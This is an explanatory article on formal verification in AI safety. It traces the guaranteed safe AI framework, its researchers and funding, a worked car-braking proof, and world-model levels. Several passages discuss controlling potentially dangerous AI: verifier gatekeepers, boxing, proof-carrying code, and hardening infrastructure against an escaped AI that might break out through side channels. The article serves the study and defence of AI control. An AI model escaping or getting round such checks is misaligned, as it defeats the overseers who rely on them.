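# Formal verification researchers in AI safety and the case for guaranteed safe AI

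## What formal verification proves and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, to establish that a system has a stated property in every case its model allows. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have also applied it to operating-system kernels such as seL4 and to aircraft systems. Since 2015, and in larger numbers since 2024, researchers who work on such proofs have moved into AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Under their best-known proposal, guaranteed safe AI, an AI system would come with a proof that it behaves acceptably, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Whether that is realistic depends largely on how a proof about a model relates to the machine the model describes.

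A verification problem consists of a system, its environment and a specification. The system is what is being checked, such as a program, a circuit or a lift controller. The environment is whatever the system interacts with, which for the lift controller means the motor, the sensors and the passengers pressing buttons. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, for instance that the doors never open while the lift is moving. A verifier takes mathematical descriptions of all three and determines whether the system meets the specification in that environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) reports that a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the specification, such as a sequence of button presses that makes the doors open while the lift is moving. Some tools also provide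 a proof when the answer is "yes".

One failed test is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but passed tests are weaker evidence that it is safe. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so it can be in infinitely many situations, and no finite set of tests reaches them all (Platzer, 2012, *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*). A proof can cover infinitely many situations because it uses symbols in place of numbers. If v stands for any speed up to some limit, one argument covers every speed up to that limit. However, the argument is about a model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a test, which covers only one run of a real robot in a real place, with a proof, which covers every run of the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

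### How tools find and check proofs

A model checker searches the model exhaustively. It starts with the system's possible starting states and repeatedly works out every state that could follow, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. The number of states multiplies with each added component, so practical tools handle large sets of states at once instead of listing them one by one. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, consider model checking good at finding counterexamples, but add that a person has to inspect them because some come from simplifications in the model and could never happen in the real system.

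To use an automated solver, an engineer writes the question as a formula. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic and other kinds of data. The engineer encodes the claim "the system follows its rules and yet the property fails" and runs the solver on it. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds in the model. Problems about motion lead to formulas over the real numbers, and a method going back to the logician Alfred Tarski can decide all of these in principle. Many practical cases finish, but Quesel and colleagues note that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

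With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes the proof and a small trusted program checks every step against the rules of logic. The source of the steps can be unreliable, because a wrong step fails the check. KeYmaera, the tool in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues, is an interactive prover for software that controls physical motion. It breaks a claim about a system into claims about its parts. If the controller can either brake or accelerate, the user needs a proof for each. A controller that runs in a loop requires an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, stays true after each pass of the loop, and implies the property being proved. KeYmaera can sometimes find the invariant itself, but otherwise the designer has to supply it.

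All these tools are designed to be sound, meaning they never report a property as true when it is false in the model. A tool is complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "don't know" would be sound. No fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete for cyber-physical systems in general (systems in which software controls or responds to physical processes, such as a car or a power grid). Tool builders therefore restrict the kinds of system their tools accept, let some searches run forever, or rely on a human when the automation gets stuck.

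### A braking car

A car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road. Its brakes can slow it by at least b metres per second every second. Its controller makes a new decision at least once every e seconds, and between decisions the car may accelerate at up to A. How large must the gap be for the controller to safely choose to accelerate?

The car can do many things during the delay, but only the worst one matters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, contains a proof that relies on the same shortcut: assume full acceleration for the entire response time, then braking. During the delay the speed rises from v to v + Ae, and the car covers

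ev + Ae²/2.

A car that brakes at b from speed u stops after u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, so it needs u²/(2b) metres. Here u is v + Ae, and the braking distance is

(v + Ae)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Ae²/2 + ev).

Adding the two distances gives the required gap:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev).

For v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the first term is 40 m and the second is 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 m, so the car needs 42.8 m.

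That covers a single decision, and the invariant extends the proof to the thousands a car makes. Mitsch and colleagues used the condition that the gap always exceeds v²/(2b), the distance needed to stop from the current speed. Braking preserves it, because every metre the car travels while braking also takes a metre off its stopping distance. Accelerating preserves it too if the gap passed the test above, because the test leaves enough room to stop from the higher speed at the end of the delay. So the condition holds after every decision, however long the drive. Their machine-checked theorem also covers robots that steer along curves around any number of stationary obstacles.

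In this proof's model, the controller may brake at each decision or, if the gap is large enough, accelerate, and the delay can be anything up to e. The model is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must cover them all. A probabilistic model might instead assign a 99.9% chance to the delay staying under 0.1 s, and the result would be a bound on the chance of a crash. That bound would be only as reliable as the assumed probabilities. A nondeterministic model requires less knowledge and gives a firmer conclusion, but the proof must give rare events the same weight as common ones.

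The model also overstates the danger, since few cars accelerate at full power through every delay. Mitsch and colleagues simplified their arithmetic by treating the area a robot can reach as a square instead of a circle, which can raise the required gap by a factor of up to √2. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. A safety proof about such a model also applies to the real system, because if no car in the model ever crashes and the real car can do only what the model allows, the real car never crashes either. The drawbacks are excess caution and counterexamples that no real car could produce.

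### The same car on a wet road

Suppose the designers measured b = 5 on dry asphalt, but in rain the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The required gap becomes 400/6 + (2/3 + 1) × 2.01, which is about 70 m. The controller still uses b = 5, so it accelerates when the gap is just over 42.8 m. A tenth of a second later, the car brakes at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 m left and hits the obstacle at about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h.

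The proof is still valid. It proves only that the car does not hit the obstacle if it can always slow by at least 5 m/s². On the wet road the car could not brake that hard, so the theorem did not apply. The model was no longer an over-approximation, because the real car could slide in a way that the model car could not.

A value of 3 is plausible. Road designers in Texas plan stopping distances around a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s², or 3.4 m/s², which TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance* justifies partly by the need to keep steering control on wet surfaces. The obvious fix is to use a lower b in the formula, and Mitsch and colleagues suggest the minimum specification of the brakes or the braking power achievable on the current terrain, but that minimum can be very low. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe following distances for two cars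 travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. The distance was 1.4 m when the following car had excellent brakes and the leading car braked poorly, but more than 600 m when the following car was on ice and the leading car was on a good surface. Drivers would not tolerate a 600 m gap on a dry motorway. On a steep enough slope, even a huge gap fails. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026), a study of vehicles driving in convoy, requires guaranteed braking to exceed the worst-case opposing forces, because otherwise no finite stopping distance can cover every case.

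Koopman and colleagues also list causes other than weather that can break the assumptions, including overheated brakes, a boulder that stops the car in front faster than its brakes could, and a cargo of slime eels spilled across the road. They chose not to put probability distributions into the formula, because that could lose much of the benefit of a proof. Instead, they propose dividing driving conditions into narrow regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a separate distance for each. The uncertainty is then limited to whether the car has correctly identified its region. This seems a real improvement, though they admit it does not eliminate the uncertainty.

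Another response is to check the assumptions while the system runs. A runtime monitor compares observations with what the model allows and can trigger a fallback when they disagree. A proof protects the real system only as far as the model is adequate, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents a method called ModelPlex as the answer to this problem. ModelPlex derives the monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. According to *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, most of the heavy reasoning happens in advance, leaving simple arithmetic on sensor values and control outputs at runtime.

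How much this helps depends on when the mismatch shows up. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats a violation as recoverable by fallback if its cause has no permanent physical effect. An example is a bad command that the monitor intercepts before it reaches the motors. Slippery asphalt is harder to handle, because a monitor that watches only the car's deceleration would flag the problem moments after braking began, when the car had about 41 m left and needed 68 m to stop. A useful warning would have to come earlier, from weather data or from the occasional brake tests that Koopman and colleagues propose. Engineers can also run monitors before a vehicle reaches the road. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a verification of rules for self-driving cars, the monitors flag points where a driving simulation departs from the formal model. Because the simulator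 is also a model, this check can miss an error that both share.

### Four assumptions behind the classical successes

Something as ordinary as rain can make a theorem irrelevant by breaking its assumptions. Formal verification has worked well despite this because its classical successes came in settings where the assumptions were easy to state and keep true.

The first was a clear boundary between system and environment. Seshia and colleagues give the examples of device drivers, which are programs that operate a piece of hardware, and cache coherence protocols, which keep a computer's copies of the same data consistent. In both cases an engineer can list the signals that cross the boundary. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to say which features of the surroundings belong in the model. The braking formula has a smaller version of this problem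 because it accounts for the road surface only through the number b.

Engineers also had to know the limits of what the environment could do, though not what it would do. Seshia and colleagues describe the usual practice as a nondeterministic, over-approximate model subject to constraints. A proof about a device driver can allow for requests in any order, including orders that never occur, with little difficulty. In traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect a similarly broad model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. Koopman and colleagues point out that if a car treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child about to run out, the result would be gridlock 24 hours a day.

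Someone also had to be able to write the specification, which is harder than it looks, even for cars. A car that never moves satisfies a safety property that forbids only collisions, as Platzer observes about a version of the braking example in which a car approaches a stoplight. A misprint in that example reverses the sign of the distance in the condition for accelerating, so a car short of the light could never meet it. The theorem as printed is still true, but it describes a car that can only brake. Platzer guards against such cases by also proving that the car can get past any given point if the light is far enough away. Koopman and colleagues found a subtler gap in the original following-distance formula for self-driving cars. The formula compared only the places where the two cars come to rest, so it could count a following car with better brakes as safe even if it would hit the one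 in front before they stopped. These properties can be expressed as distances, but for a component that has to recognise humans in a camera image, Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would even be, and recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead.

Finally, people could inspect how the system worked. In most traditional applications it was a C program or a circuit description, and modelling it mainly meant removing irrelevant detail. Provers use this structure by splitting a program at its branches and finding an invariant for each loop. A trained neural network is also available in full, as a long list of numbers, but no engineer chose them for reasons that a proof could reuse. Seshia and colleagues expected that modelling such a network would need new techniques even after training had stopped. If the network keeps learning in use, the proof soon applies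 only to an earlier version.

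## Who moved into AI safety, and by what route

Verification researchers began receiving funding for AI safety well before anyone knew how to verify trained networks. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched an AI safety grants programme funded by Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Its later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists a total of $6.5 million.

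Only a few of the 37 projects were about verification. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed the KeYmaera prover, received $200,000 for faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems. Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to verify mathematical properties of AI systems, and Ramana Kumar had a project on self-referential reasoning in proof assistants. Platzer and Aiken together received less than 5% of the money, about a fifth of the $1.5 million that went to a research centre on AI strategy under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

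Platzer's group had successfully used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The work took a lot of effort, which was worthwhile mainly because so many aircraft would carry the system, and his proposal aimed to reduce that effort. Aiken planned to work on inference algorithms, which update a system's beliefs when new evidence arrives. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes a plan for his team to implement several standard algorithms and prove that each one follows the laws of probability. The proofs would cover the calculation but not the probabilistic model fed into it.

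Kumar's project was closer to the worries about superintelligence that had motivated much of the programme. Suppose an AI system can rewrite itself but should do so only if the new version is safe. If the new version will act on its own proofs, the old one has to establish that whatever the new one proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because no consistent proof system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. Logicians had worked out partial solutions on paper. Kumar proposed to implement them, partly to interest the people who build proof assistants.

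IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory and another grantee in the same round, thought this was the wrong approach. It objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the world inaccurately and incompletely. It also cited the self-reference problem that Kumar was studying, and argued that finding useful self-modifications that are provably beneficial would take either enormous foresight or an intractable search. IDSIA instead wanted to build systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. This approach doesn't need a proof, but it has the same weakness as testing.

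The list of grantees is only a rough guide to where verification expertise went. Moshe Vardi of Rice University helped create the theory behind modern model checking, but his $69,000 grant was for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. Stefano Ermon, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, proposed probabilistic reasoning with "certificates" of accuracy, an idea he explicitly took from formal verification.

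### The 17 authors of the 2024 position paper

The name "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with 17 authors. The paper lists its authors' affiliations but not their training, so sorting them by field, as this section does below, is partly a matter of judgement.

| Home field | Authors and affiliations in 2024 |
|---|---|
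| Verification and control | Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Clark Barrett (Stanford), Sanjit Seshia (Berkeley), Jeannette Wing (Columbia), Ding Zhao (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Machine learning, AI and cognitive science | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Christian Szegedy (xAI), Tan Zhi-Xuan (MIT), Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT) |
| Alignment research and its organisations | David "davidad" Dalrymple (ARIA), Joar Skalse (Oxford), Nora Ammann (PIBBSS), Ben Goldhaber (FAR AI) |
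| Physics | Max Tegmark (MIT), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research) |
| Logic and causation | Joseph Halpern (Cornell) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Zhao works on autonomous vehicles and is closer to control than to proof, and Omohundro trained as a physicist but has spent most of his career in computing. On a generous count, five of the 17 authors came from verification or control, and the two lead authors, Dalrymple and Skalse, both came from alignment research. The paper therefore looks more like alignment and machine-learning researchers recruiting some verification researchers than like verification researchers moving into AI safety as a group.

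The position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues grew out of a meeting in Berkeley. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the scientists there had "independently converged" on the same family of approaches. The publication dates give this some support. The paper names seven earlier research agendas as central examples, published between 2020 and 2024, and each came from at least one of the paper's authors. But separate publication is weak evidence of independence, because some of these researchers already had ties. Tegmark was president of FLI when it made the 2015 grants, Seshia and Russell worked at the same university, and Tegmark and Omohundro wrote one of the seven agendas together.

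### Extending a programme or changing course

Platzer is the clearest case of someone who extended work he was already doing. *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) lists the results of his grant's first year, which were mostly improvements to the prover. His group released the source code of the prover's successor, KeYmaera X, wrote new proof-search routines, published a logic for independently checkable proof certificates and rebuilt an undergraduate course around the tool. The group left models of AI-based systems for the second year. This order made sense, since a faster prover helps with every later proof, but someone who knew only the project's title would overestimate how much of the early work was about AI.

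This work was eventually applied to neural networks. In a later Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars talk, Samuel Teuber, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, described provably safe neural network controllers using differential dynamic logic, which underlies KeYmaera.

Barrett, too, has mostly extended his earlier work, though he has taken on more new roles. He directs Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning and co-directs its Center for AI Safety. In Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *When AI met AR*, he discussed how AI and automated reasoning could work together. He also helps lead CSLib, a library intended to do for computer science what Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, does for mathematics. Seshia had set out the difficulties of verifying AI in 2016, eight years before the position paper, which gave his existing line of research a new name and more allies.

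Quinn Dougherty changed course more sharply, having told people in AI safety for several years that formal verification was not what they needed. Proof assistants had played a large part in Dougherty's career, but Dougherty objected to the plan to write alignment down as a specification and prove an AI system correct. In July 2024, in the first issue of the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty explained that the newer proposals were more attractive because they treated safety as a matter of degree, and admitted to a bias towards plans that could use experience with proof assistants. Many people in this field share that bias, since they have good reason to hope that their skills matter for AI.

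Kathleen Fisher led HACMS, a project on hard-to-hack military systems at the US defence research agency DARPA. She then directed the cybersecurity initiative at RAND, a research organisation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. In February 2026 she became chief executive of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme built around the idea of guaranteed safe AI, but Fisher runs the whole agency, so her appointment is only partly a move into AI safety.

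Nora Ammann moved in the opposite direction, from AI safety towards formal verification. Her ARIA biography lists complex systems, the philosophy of science, political theory and AI, but not formal verification. She co-founded PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and led it from 2021. She writes in *New Executive Team & Board* that she had not considered leaving until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply for a job on Safeguarded AI. Tan and Goldhaber, two of her co-authors on the position paper, joined the PIBBSS board when she left. ARIA announced in *Term-limited by design* (April 2026) that she had taken over the programme from Dalrymple. So while verification specialists were joining alignment researchers, people from alignment research were also hiring and funding verification specialists.

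Halpern and Wing's most visible step into AI safety was signing the paper. Neither is among the announced speakers of the main seminar series, but both had already contributed ideas. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Halpern's work on causation as one possible basis for a formal definition of harm, and they group Wing's 2021 agenda with six others. The author list doesn't show who drafted which argument or who gave unpublished advice.

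### Seminars, small organisations and public money

The most regular meeting place has been an online seminar run by Orpheus Lummis, a Montreal organiser. It began in April 2024 as the Provable AI Safety Seminars and was renamed to reflect a broader scope, according to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*. The first year's eight talks ranged from the verification of neural networks to a proposal for "planetary-scale" AI safety. At least four of the position paper's authors have spoken in the series: Bengio, Omohundro, Tan and Barrett, who is the only one of the four from the verification field.

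The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars have a small audience. *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review* (Lummis, 2024) reports about 230 subscribers and 490 sign-ups by December 2024. The recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time, or about five minutes per view. A later funding request, Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, gives about 260 subscribers and 15 to 25 live participants per session. The event page for Omohundro's talk, *Provable AI Safety* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, 2024), lists 68 attendees, but that count probably includes everyone who registered.

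The seminars also cost little to run and depended heavily on one person. Their only outside funding by the time of the request was $6,000 for six months of 2024, and they stopped for two months that year when Lummis had an accident. The newsletter also went quiet in the summer of 2025, after Dougherty broke an ankle. A scientist who had moved into AI safety from another field commented on the funding request that such talks were a crucial way to meet people, because the usual training programmes gave guaranteed safe AI little room. One of those programmes, MATS, has since listed a stream under Ammann, though MATS's *Nora Ammann* gives the stream's focus as founding organisations and building the field.

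In-person meetings announced on the *guaranteed-safe-ai* mailing list included a two-day gathering on AI and formal verification in Berkeley in December 2024 and a symposium on AI verification in Zagreb in July 2025. The online series was still attracting verification academics in May 2026, when the speaker was Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar May 2026*). Singh develops formal certification methods for frontier AI and has funding from both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

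A few small organisations tried to turn the idea into jobs and products. Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing gave an early seminar on proving safety for narrow AI outputs, and Atlas began drafting a roadmap for the field. Dougherty thought the field badly needed one, ideally with estimates of how many people each task would take. Atlas later became involved in CSLib. The Quantitative AI Safety Initiative advertised for a research engineer in 2024, mainly to work on ideas from Tegmark and Omohundro. In autumn 2025 the Beneficial AI Foundation was preparing to launch its main product, VeriLib, a platform for verified software.

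Venture capital also came in, especially for companies that use Lean. In *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty warned that this money would not improve AI security by default and expected most of the new mathematics companies to turn to software in 2026. By spring 2026 there was enough activity for a hackathon and a fellowship with 14 mentors or streams, both on secure program synthesis, in which AI writes software together with evidence that it is correct. *Apr May 2026 AI security via formal methods* (2026) also introduced three new companies. For an engineer who already writes proofs, taking a job at such a company is a much smaller change than joining an alignment group, but the work may have little to do with AI safety.

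### Why the newsletter changed its name

In late 2025 Dougherty dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from the newsletter's title and renamed it *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods?* By mid-2026 the issues were titled *AI Security via Formal Methods*.

The main complaint was about the word "guarantee". Dougherty sees proofs as one slice in a Swiss cheese model of safety, in which every layer has holes but several layers together stop most failures. That view had made the 2024 proposals appealing, but their name suggested a single layer with no holes. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty locates the holes in the gap between the specification and the world, which a proof about the program does not close.

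Dougherty concluded from this that nobody should try to prove an AI system "correct", and that people should instead prove properties of the ordinary software around it. One use of such proofs is to harden infrastructure such as power grids, so that an escaped AI system would have less to exploit. Another is to let the AI affect the world only through code that it can prove meets a human-written specification. Dougherty still expected that a superintelligent system could find a way out, for instance through a side channel, which is a physical effect that the specification leaves out. Dougherty was betting that AI systems would become very good at writing proofs before they became that dangerous.

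Omohundro, who had suggested the newsletter's original name, disagreed. He told Dougherty in an email that he would rather close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace layered defences. His strategy needs an adequate formal account of a system's surroundings, while Dougherty's can work with only a specification of some software.

With the new name, Dougherty also hoped to reach a different audience. Dougherty wanted AI security teams to know what to ask of formal methods specialists, and wanted those specialists to see AI security as their most important customer. Some of this was already happening. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026) addresses formal methods readers who may wonder who the people worried about AI and extinction are. By then so much work on secure program synthesis was appearing that Dougherty stopped covering the whole subject and wrote only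 about its uses in AI security. One newsletter is weak evidence about a whole field, but Safeguarded AI made a similar turn towards cybersecurity within months.

### Headcounts and expert rankings

There is no good count of verification researchers in AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones. A reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named. The method starts from organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, so it could easily miss a professor who spends a third of the week on the subject, and Barrett, Seshia and Platzer are all professors. Even a better count would reveal little about influence. A single widely used solver could matter more than 20 full-time posts, and no headcount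 can show whether an AI company builds anything differently because of verification research.

The best available ranking of research areas in technical AI safety and security comes from *Expert Survey*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents scored their agreement with two statements, from 1 to 5, for each area they rated. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers who ran the survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

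Formal verification of AI systems ranked 54th of the 76 areas with enough responses. Its 11 raters averaged 3.82 for importance, close to "agree", and 3.09 for tractability, close to "neutral". Applications of control theory ranked 72nd. Verifiable and robust AI architectures, a related area, ranked 45th, with 12 raters and the widest disagreement in the survey. Its two scores had variances of 2.63 and 2.97, where an even split between 1s and 5s would give about 4, so some respondents evidently rated this work very high and others very low.

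The samples are too small for the exact ranks to mean much. For verifiable architectures, the variances imply a standard error of about half a point on each average. Formal verification would have ranked about 40th if its tractability score had been half a point higher. The definition of tractability also counts against work that needs more than two years or $10 million. The survey closed in March 2025, before much of the progress in AI-written proofs.

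Still, the lukewarm score fits other signs of doubt from that period. In 2024 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then allocating grants through Manifund, told Dougherty that he was pessimistic about guaranteed safe AI and unlikely to fund it. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only areas they knew. But the answers were anonymous, so the 11 who rated formal verification could have been specialists judging their own field or alignment researchers who had considered it and chosen other work.

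## The guaranteed safe AI framework

The 2024 position paper gave one name and definition to several research agendas, some concerned with verifying self-driving cars and others with controlling superintelligence. All of them aimed to build AI systems with a mathematical assurance of safety, relative to an explicit model of their surroundings. The researchers behind them still disagreed about who should write that model, whether the finished system could be a neural network, and how firm the assurance had to be.

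### Where the ideas came from

In 2016 Seshia and colleagues listed five obstacles to verified AI. Three were the problems with environments, specifications and trained networks described above. The other two were the limits of existing proof tools and the lack of a reliable way to build a learning system that meets its specification from the outset. They proposed a design principle for each obstacle. For the environment, they suggested working backwards from the property to be proved. Engineers designing a self-driving car would look for a set of assumptions sufficient to guarantee the property, which the car could check with its own sensors as it drives, rather than describe traffic in full. A simpler, verified backup could take over when the main system fails. They expected such runtime measures to remain necessary because they doubted that anyone could make a self-driving car correct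 by construction.

A conventional proof shows that a program has some property in a given environment. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2021) argued that a proof about a machine-learned model also needs explicit assumptions about data, including data the model has yet to encounter. A hiring tool trained on one group of applicants should also be fair to future groups, but it doesn't need to be fair on every conceivable dataset, so someone has to specify which datasets the proof covers. If that specification rests on the same assumptions used to build the model, the proof is circular. Wing suggested checking the specification with separate statistical methods, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

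Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, started from the problem of a superintelligent opponent. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could therefore use its work without trusting its motives. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a hierarchy of "provably compliant" systems that starts with hardware, such as a chip that runs only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. They call such programs "proof-carrying code", a term from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Above the hardware are "provable contracts", secure devices that check an action against a specification before a drone, a factory or a DNA synthesiser can carry it out. Whether anyone could write the specification for the DNA synthesiser is disputed. "Meta-contracts" control how people create and change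 the other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) said that "provable" should mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, a much stronger claim than most verification researchers make. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms and write programs and proofs, and the deployed systems would run the resulting ordinary code. Tegmark still recommended this division of labour, under the name vericoding, in *Provably Safe AI* (2025).

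In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) kept the neural network but put a gatekeeper in front of it. If the network is meant to balance an electricity grid, a general-purpose AI model first helps engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. Another copy of the AI model, adapted differently, searches for a proof that the controller stays within a stated risk limit and outputs a proof certificate, which a small, formally verified program can check. A third process trains the controller, favouring networks that are easy to verify. If verification of the high-performance controller fails, the system switches to a backup with stronger guarantees but worse performance. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade countries to use the most powerful AI only in this way. By May 2026, in a second version of the programme's thesis,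 also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considered timely agreement on such a restriction less likely.

Bengio's main concern in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* was a system that is confidently wrong about catastrophic harm. Ordinary training tends to produce one set of predictions, even when the data fit several explanations. The "cautious scientist" would instead keep many theories and weight them by the evidence. If theories with 90% of the weight predict that an action is harmless and the rest give it a 50% chance of disaster, the average risk is 5%, whereas using only the best-supported theory would give an estimate of zero.

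Bengio has since put more emphasis on keeping the predictor free of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the "Scientist AI" as non-agentic, meaning it does not plan or act to achieve anything. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for one version of it. They worry that training a system on the results of its outputs could give it goals nobody specified, so they train the predictor only to approximate the probabilities that the evidence supports.

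### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. Their Definition 3.1 adds three conditions. The specification has to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, over-approximating where feasible. For example, a braking model that leaves out rain does not meet this condition.

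The framework includes a world model because safety is mostly about outcomes. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It might show that a medical program never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but it couldn't show that 50 milligrams won't injure a particular patient, because that depends on the patient's body.

An appendix states the definition mathematically. A policy is a rule that uses everything the system has observed and done so far to choose an action or assign a probability to each action. The world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution covers risks that can be quantified, and using a set of them allows for cases where the right probabilities are unknown. The specification assigns every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The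 verifier computes or estimates a range for that value, and the system qualifies if the range is acceptable.

Suppose the value is the chance of a collision in an hour of driving, and the limit is one in 100,000. The car would pass if the verifier returned "between zero and one in a million", but not if it returned "between zero and 1%", even if the true chance was zero. The definition also allows verifiers that keep narrowing the range for as long as they run, though the printed condition has the inclusion sign reversed, so the range could only widen over time.

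The definition does not depend on how developers made the AI system or whether anyone understands it. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI system mostly restricted the channels through which it could act. Guaranteed safe AI instead restricts the content of the system's outputs, allowing an output through only if the verifier approves it.

### World models from level 0 to level 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

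| Level | World model | Illustration for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recorded driving |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network that generates realistic road scenes |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models they already trust | A network that proposes many models of traffic and should give accepted ones enough weight |
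| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models of driver behaviour that traffic engineers have read and approved |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | A braking model with a proof that it allows everything the physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the braking software never divides by zero, whatever happens on the road |

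Level 5 is the strongest, but it works only for properties that do not depend on the surroundings. It does not work for collision avoidance, for example, because no car can avoid collisions in every possible world.

The earlier agendas favor different parts of this scale. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider this the best way to understand a model's assumptions. They place such models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The braking model that assumed 5 m/s² on every road was written by hand, and nobody had derived that number from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that people could write an adequate model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem unaided. Language models might help by writing probabilistic programs, which describe how likely different events are. The result could reach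 level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how carefully people audit it.

Bengio's learned distribution over theories belongs at level 2, or higher with additional checks. Its main difficulty is that the exact weights are usually intractable to calculate. Neural networks can approximate them, and more training should improve the approximation, but an action may need approval long before the approximation converges. Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4, with AI doing much of the modelling and human teams auditing it.

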